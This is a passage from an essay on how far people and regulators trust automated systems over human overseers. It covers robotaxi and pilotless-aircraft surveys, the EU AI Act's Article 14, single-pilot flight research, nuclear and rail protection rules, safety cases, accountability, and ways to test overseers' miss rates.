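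Even estimates of how many people have ridden in a self-driving car vary. Pew found 5%, Batur and Pendyala found 7%, and Gizmodo reports that Gallup found about one in ten. Some respondents may have counted a trip in a car with driver assistance. Because survey results differ by about a factor of two on something people have done, small differences in how people say they feel deserve little weight.

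### How safe people say a car must be

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) asked 499 people whether traffic risks of different sizes were acceptable. Some people judged self-driving cars and others judged human-driven ones. Comparing the two groups, the researchers estimated that self-driving cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones to be equally accepted. Half of the respondents hoped for a risk about a hundred times lower than the current one.

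Waymo's reported rate of injury crashes, between a fifth and a sixth of the human rate, would meet the lower demand. Nobody could show in any reasonable time that a car's death rate met the higher demand. RAND's figure of 275 million miles without a death would become 27.5 billion, which would take Waymo more than 130 years to drive at 4 million miles a week.

In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) tested two explanations for why people demand so much safety from automated cars, using three studies with 4,566 participants. The first was algorithm aversion, and participants did require more safety from an automated car than from a human driving them. The second was that people overrate their own driving, and participants who believed they were safer drivers required more safety from the car. Both biases proved hard to change.

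The second explanation is partly reasonable, because a driver who really is safer than average would be worse off in a car that is only as safe as the average driver. Most drivers can also be safer than average. If 10 drivers in every 100 crash five times as often as the rest, the other 90 are all safer than average. Fortune (2018) reports that 73% of drivers in AAA's survey considered themselves better than average, which doesn't by itself prove that they were wrong. But people also overestimate their own safety, and a driver who does so may turn down a car that would protect them.

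Safety may not be the only reason people avoid robotaxis. hi-tech.ua's *Robotaxis still not mainstream* describes a March 2026 poll of 2,081 people in which 42% said they would refuse to ride in one even if it were completely safe. Some of them presumably did not believe it could be. Others may like driving or want a driver to talk to, and more crash statistics would not persuade them.

### Aircraft without pilots

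In 2017 the bank UBS surveyed about 8,000 people on pilotless airliners. Of these, 54% said they were unlikely to take a flight without a pilot, and 17% said they were likely to. About half said they would not buy a ticket even if it were cheaper.

No airline offered pilotless flights, so respondents had to imagine both the aircraft and the evidence for its safety, which made their reluctance reasonable. Passengers already rely on computers to move the control surfaces of an A320, but they know that two pilots are on board. Answers about flying with no pilot are also a poor guide to how people would feel about flying with one pilot, who could still deal with some of the malfunctions that crews handle now.

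### Whether fear predicts use

A self-driving car company can find enough riders even if most of the country is afraid of its cars. The United States has roughly 235 million licensed drivers, so the 13% who would trust a self-driving car are about 30 million people. Waymo has fewer than 4,500 cars. For now, its growth depends on that minority and on how many cars it can supply, although the majority's fear may influence politicians.

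Turning down a robotaxi in a poll also has no consequences for the respondent. Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* reports that 53% of drivers said in 2025 that they would not choose to ride in one, and in Marist Poll's *Majority of Americans Not Likely to Ride in Self-Driving Taxi* (2025), 56% said they were unlikely to try one. Some of these people will probably change their minds late at night, when a robotaxi is two minutes away and the next taxi is twenty. To find out how many, researchers would have to compare people's answers with their later trips, but most studies measure only intentions. *Global drivers and barriers to the public acceptance of autonomous vehicles* (2026), which covers Level 3 cars in 17 countries, relies on self-reports and did not fully capture the experience of drivers who had used one.

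Drivers' stated trust in driver assistance can differ widely from how they use it. Trust in Level 2 systems rose in the AAA Foundation's surveys, yet the foundation cites studies in which drivers often switched such systems off or gave up using them, and evidence that some drivers turned to other tasks while the system was on. Drivers who switch the system off may be relying on it too little, while those who turn to other tasks are relying on it too much. A survey question about trust would not reveal either behaviour.

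### What engineers expect

Professionals know their systems better than the public does, but far fewer of them have answered surveys. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields that included car software, defence, energy and banking. They asked mainly about using generative AI to build software and building it into products. The practitioners expected people to move from approving each action ("in the loop") to monitoring ("on the loop").

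One reason is the volume of AI-generated code. A development lead at a company that makes crew-planning software for airlines said that AI now generated 22% of its production code, and Bosch and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI produces code faster than people can review it. If reviewers are already skimming, formal approval protects little, and giving it up may lose less than it seems to. But in experiments, people were bad at monitoring whenever they had other work to do. The engineers' forecast of what companies will do is not evidence that it will be safe.

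The interviewees' standards also varied widely. One architect of driver-assistance software aimed for a failure rate of one in 100 million hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take 300 million hours of testing without a failure. At a government ministry, 94% of staff used generative AI daily while officials were still writing the rules. Bosch and colleagues chose their interviewees for variety, so the 18 interviews can show that such differences exist but not how common each approach is.

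### Running a plant by hand for more than two days

Many organisations plan for people to take over if the computers fail. In a survey by the SANS Institute, which trains cybersecurity staff, only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours. Some of the other organisations could presumably run part of a plant manually or keep going for a day, and some respondents may not have known. The answers are also estimates, and an organisation that has never tried manual operation may overestimate or underestimate its ability.

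Even so, the finding is a serious problem for plans that name people as the fallback. Most discussion of human overseers is about whether they notice a failure and react in time. In a long outage, they may do both and still fail on the third day because there are too few of them to cover every shift. If one serious outage in ten lasts longer than 48 hours, and a plant can't run by hand for longer than that, its human fallback will fail in at least 10% of serious outages, however skilled the operators are.

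Cyberattacks make long outages more likely, because staff can't safely restart the computers until they know the intruder has gone. In March 2019, ransomware struck the aluminium maker Norsk Hydro, which switched some plants to manual operation but took weeks to restore its systems. Its experience shows that people can take over from computers at that scale, as long as the equipment still has manual controls and enough people know how to use them.

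A company that can't run by hand for long should probably plan openly to shut down if stopping is safe, as it is at International Paper's mill in Mansfield. A water supplier can't stop for a week, so it has to pay for the ability to run by hand or for a second, independent control system. Either way, the plan needs to state how many people it takes to keep the plant running by hand and how many hours they can do it. The most convincing evidence for those figures would be an exercise that lasts into a third day, with the computers off and the ordinary staff on shift.

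## What laws, standards and regulators require

Unlike people who say in a survey whom they trust, regulators can decide who has the final authority over a machine. Their rules are therefore evidence of whom institutions rely on when a mistake could kill someone. The evidence is imperfect because a rule may also reflect cost, lobbying or technology that has since improved.

### Official advice on AI in industrial plants

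On 3 December 2025, nine government agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint advice on using AI in operational technology. The document, CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), is voluntary. It uses the Purdue Model, a common way of dividing an industrial plant into layers, to show where different kinds of AI might work:

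| Level | What it contains | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Supplying data to train models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small predictive models that spot anomalies or keep equipment in a known safe state |
| 2 | Supervision of one process | Detecting early signs of equipment trouble |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | Predicting maintenance needs and advising operators |
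| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and AI agents that improve office work |

Predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, where they may analyse plant data but do not operate the valves. The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions, because they can invent plausible but false information.

The agencies also advise companies to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, citing safety and delays in the AI's response. The delays are a better reason to keep AI out of fast control loops altogether, because having a person approve a slow model's commands doesn't make it faster. The US National Security Agency's summary of the advice (NSA, 2025) recommends a human in the loop for "critical decisions", so how often a person is involved depends largely on which decisions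 a company considers critical.

The same document gives reasons to doubt human operators as a safeguard. Operators who depend on AI may lose the skills to run equipment manually, as Bainbridge feared, and may miss a danger that the AI also misses. When AI controls equipment directly, problems can also escalate before operators notice them. The agencies suggest training staff to check the AI's output against other sensors and their own senses.

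They also tell companies to compare how often false alarms occur with how often real faults do. When faults are rare, most alarms can be false even with a good monitor, and operators will probably stop taking them seriously.

The agencies are mainly concerned about software whose behaviour engineers can't predict or explain. They want plants to be able to fall back from AI to conventional automation or manual control. They don't prefer people to machines in general, and they accept simple programmed logic as an established part of industrial safety systems. Yokogawa's learning controller probably fits the spirit of this advice, even though it set valves without approval, because conventional interlocks could still shut the plant down.

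### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European Union law requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples, including safety components in critical infrastructure and in products such as surgical robots. The current text of the requirement, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, says developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, reject or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state.

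Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action, so an overseer can monitor the system and intervene when necessary. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border control. The article sets no limit on how many of a system's errors an overseer may miss.

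*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) points out that Article 14 of the EU AI Act particularly concerns risks that remain after a developer has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and cybersecurity. Overseers would therefore have to deal with the failures that engineers could not remove, an arrangement Bainbridge criticised in 1983.

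Developers must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, but awareness only partly helps. In Skitka's study, students who were taught about such errors got better at rejecting wrong instructions, but not at noticing events the aid had missed.

Article 14 did not yet apply in late 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the requirements for high-risk AI because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

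The regulation also removed machinery from Article 14's direct scope. The European Commission must write matching requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028. In aviation, the Commission must take the AI Act's requirements into account when it makes rules about AI safety components. Much of the equipment that moves or flies will therefore come under its own industry's rules.

Two other provisions affect how many controllers Article 14 will cover. The first exempts most systems already on the market when the requirements begin to apply, unless their design changes significantly. A manufacturer can also keep selling new units of an old model. The exemption makes sense if the old design has a long safety record, but it may discourage manufacturers from making safety improvements.

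The second is a revised definition of a safety component. Software counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people, even if it is meant only to improve efficiency and performs no safety function. An AI program that saves electricity at a waterworks could qualify if a malfunction could make the water unsafe.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only provide more time. Raposo thinks the Act requires too much of high-risk systems, but people who support its requirements also have reason to worry about the delay. Sixteen more months will make oversight under Article 14 more effective only if somebody uses them to find out what overseers can do.

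### Why airliners still need two pilots

European rules require two pilots on commercial flights in any turbojet, and in other aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Manufacturers asked the EU's aviation regulator, EASA, to consider letting one pilot fly during the cruise while the other sleeps. EASA set the condition that such flights be at least as safe as those with two pilots at the controls.

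*Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025), written for EASA by outside researchers, assesses a plan to leave one pilot alone for 120 to 150 minutes while the other rests. Airlines can already let one pilot nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up fully. In a simulator, crews had difficulty working as a team again when a problem cut the rest period short. The resting pilot had only just woken up and had lost track of the flight.

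The simulator study found that grogginess had no effect on crew performance, but it had few participants. Earlier research suggests that grogginess can last up to 35 minutes. In another simulator experiment, most pilots had trouble keeping to a fixed recovery period during an emergency, and some called it unrealistic. The emergency on Air France 447 lasted less than five minutes, so a sleeping colleague would have been little help. However, that flight crashed even though two pilots were awake at the controls when the trouble began.

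AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) quotes the project's conclusion that equivalent safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpits. The researchers lacked evidence that the plan was safe enough, partly because manufacturers had not given them details of the systems meant to support a lone pilot. They did not show that it was dangerous, so better evidence could change the conclusion.

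Medical standards for pilots give an idea of how much the second pilot is supposed to contribute. A traditional calculation in aviation medicine, known as the 1% rule, starts with a pilot who has a 1% chance of sudden incapacitation in a year. That is roughly one chance in a million per hour. The calculation then assumes that a tenth of flying time is critical, and that the second pilot fails to take over in one case out of 100:

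0.000001 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.000000001, or one in a billion hours

The second pilot's miss rate, *m*, is therefore 1%. This is far lower than the miss rates in the monitoring experiments, but a collapsed colleague is easier to notice than a subtle computer fault. An aircraft with one pilot would need an automatic system that could take over about as reliably as a second pilot. Such systems exist for some small aircraft. In 2020 the US regulator, the FAA, approved one that can land the aircraft if the pilot stops responding.

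Regulators can also withdraw permission to fly alone. In September 2026 the FAA ended an authorisation for single pilots to fly Cessna Citation jets, citing safety concerns and widespread noncompliance with the former rules (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*). In Europe, EASA is moving towards specific requirements for AI in aviation (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*).

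### Human judgement over weapons

The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Senior officials must normally review such a weapon before formal development and again before the military uses it. Certain weapons supervised by operators are exempt, such as those defending a ship or base against attacks that leave people too little time to respond. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second covers 10 kilometres in about 33 seconds. A crew that had to approve every shot might deal with one missile in that time, but probably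 not with ten at once.

Many campaigners want a stricter rule, which they call meaningful human control. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace the term to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36. The term became a central subject of United Nations talks in 2014, but governments have not agreed on a definition. The United States has criticised it as subjective and ambiguous, although the word it uses instead, "appropriate", is at least as open to interpretation.

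Neither wording ensures that the person knows enough to decide well. The attack at Minab could have complied with a rule requiring human judgement and still destroyed the school.

### Rules that put the machine first

In nuclear power, regulators rely on machines for the fastest emergency decisions. US design rules require a reactor to have a protection system that automatically starts a shutdown when conditions approach safety limits. Once a protective action begins, it must run to completion, and operators must deliberately reset the system afterward. British regulators go further in their guidance, expecting designers not to rely on human intervention for roughly the first 30 minutes.

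Operators, like the machine, can still start a reactor shutdown, but they can't easily cancel one. This lets them act on dangers that only a person notices, while limiting *g*, the rate of harmful interventions. An unnecessary shutdown costs money and puts some strain on the equipment, but it is usually much less dangerous than failing to shut down when necessary.

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 shows why cancelling a machine's action can be dangerous. The plant's automatic systems responded correctly, shutting down the reactor and starting emergency pumps to supply cooling water. A misleading instrument reading convinced the operators there was too much water, so they cut back the flow, and about half of the core melted.

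Railways give a machine similar authority over the driver. In September 2008 a commuter train in Los Angeles passed a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The driver had been sending text messages. A month later, Congress required many US main lines to install positive train control, which stops a train if the crew does not slow down for a signal, a speed limit or a work zone. Railways completed the work in December 2020, five years after the original deadline.

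US accident investigators had recommended such systems since about 1970. Cost and technical difficulty probably explain much more of the fifty-year gap than a lack of trust does. The government estimated that the costs would far exceed the expected safety benefits. An institution may decide not to pay for a machine even if it agrees that the machine would be a better safeguard.

Rules for cars leave the driver more authority. Since July 2024 the European Union has required automatic emergency braking in all new cars. The driver can override the system or switch it off, but it comes back on the next time the car starts. In April 2024 the US road safety agency, NHTSA, issued a rule requiring cars, by September 2029, to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 miles per hour. Carmakers challenged the rule in court, arguing that available technology could not meet the standard.

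Since the Überlingen disaster, international rules have also given collision-avoidance computers priority over air traffic controllers when their instructions conflict. Like the reactor and railway systems, these computers must do a narrow task quickly. Such rules are good evidence that institutions will trust a machine over a person for a well-defined emergency response, but weak evidence of how far regulators would trust one to run an entire flight or plant.

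### A safety case in place of a driver

Examiners can license a human driver after a short road test because they can assume the driver already knows, for example, what a child is and that a flooded road may be dangerous. Nobody can assume this of a driverless car, so regulators and standards bodies increasingly ask for a safety case, a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

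A safety case starts with a general claim, such as that a car is safe enough to carry passengers in Phoenix in dry weather. The developer divides this into narrower claims, for example that the car detects pedestrians at night and can stop safely if a sensor fails, and supports each one with tests, simulations and road records. UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, describes what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should cover. It also calls for developers to revise the argument when experience contradicts it. Waymo's difficulties with closed freeway lanes are the kind of evidence that should lead to a revision.

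EU rules from 2022 suggest a target of one death per 10 million hours of operation, though manufacturers may justify another measure. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take 30 million hours without a death. At 25 miles per hour, that is 750 million miles, almost three times the distance Waymo's cars had driven by June 2026. A manufacturer therefore can't show through road tests alone that a car meets the target before selling it. It needs other reasons to believe the car is safe, and must set them out in the safety case.

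This flexibility is also the method's main weakness. The company writes the argument, has an interest in its success and knows much more about the car than the regulator. A reviewer can check the evidence for each claim but may not notice that an important claim is missing. For example, if the company never considered hand signals from police officers, a long and well-supported argument might not mention them.

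Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is a stricter standard than the average driver, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. While an approved car drives itself, the person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for how it drives, and the company that obtained approval is responsible for keeping it safe and legal. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

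### Who can answer for a decision

Accountability is a reason to keep a person as the safeguard even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. Unlike a person, a machine cannot explain a decision, apologise for it, lose a licence or go to prison in a way that satisfies a victim. Somebody who expects to answer for the outcome may also take more care, although Mosier, Skitka and Heers found no significant effect from making pilots accountable. The agencies' advice on industrial AI includes a version of the accountability argument, that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety.

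Liu and Xu describe the argument's philosophical basis, which Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven adapted from earlier work on moral responsibility. On this view, people are responsible for what a process does if the process responds to good reasons for acting differently and is in some sense their own. A reactor operator who could recognise a reason to stop heating, and could stop it, would meet these conditions. The staff at Louisville did not fully meet them, because they did not understand the danger and could not open the vent.

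The argument does not show that the accountable person must be at the controls. Britain's law holds a company responsible for a self-driving car, and the company's engineers have months to consider a decision that an overseer would have to make in seconds. The objection is that responsibility can disappear among hundreds of employees, and a large company may treat a fine as an ordinary expense. Requiring a named executive or engineer to approve the safety case would answer part of that objection.

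The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish raises a more serious objection in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), where she argues that blame for a failure in an automated system often falls on a person who had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a human overseer can absorb blame and protect the technology and the company that built it.

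The Uber crash in Tempe fits this description only partly. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Some of the blame was fair, because the operator had been watching a phone. But Uber had disabled the Volvo's automatic braking, among other decisions, and prosecutors decided in 2019 that the company was not criminally liable.

Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, objects to human oversight rules themselves. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green reviewed 41 policies and found that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies require. Such rules can then do harm by making a flawed system seem acceptable, because an agency that might otherwise have had to abandon the system can point to the person checking its output.

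Green's examples come mainly from public decisions, such as those in courts and welfare offices, where officials may disagree about the right answer. It is easier to tell whether an operator correctly closed a steam valve, but the objection still applies to any plant that uses an overseer to justify a controller it could not otherwise defend. Green proposes that before agencies may use an algorithm, they must first show that it suits the job and then provide evidence that people can oversee it as planned.

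### Testing the overseer

Supporters of human oversight can reply that Green's evidence is a reason to design that oversight better. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, which a company can at least partly measure. They also recommend several layers of oversight. One person might correct individual outputs as they appear, while developers look for patterns across weeks of data and a compliance officer checks whether the system meets legal requirements. The developers and the compliance officer work under less time pressure, but they can prevent only future harm.

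Airport security already tests its human monitors this way. Many X-ray machines insert images of weapons into pictures of passengers' bags, and supervisors count how many each screener catches. A plant could similarly show operators simulated faults during ordinary shifts, as long as their responses could not disturb the real process. If an operator missed 10 out of 100 such faults, the true miss rate would probably be between 5% and 18%. The vigilance research suggests that the practice might also help operators notice real faults.

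This would be much better evidence than a document stating that an operator is present and has a stop button. But it would measure *m* only for faults that somebody thought to simulate, and a person is usually kept to deal with faults nobody foresaw. It would also provide little evidence about *g*. A harmful intervention that happens once in several million hours would not show up in a hundred exercises, and an operator who knows that many alarms are tests may respond differently to a real one.

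A regulator could still require companies to report the miss rate and to show what happens when an overseer intervenes unnecessarily. The technical standards for Article 14 of the AI Act could include these requirements. Article 14's requirement was postponed partly because the Act's standards were delayed, which leaves time to add a test of the overseers as well as the software.
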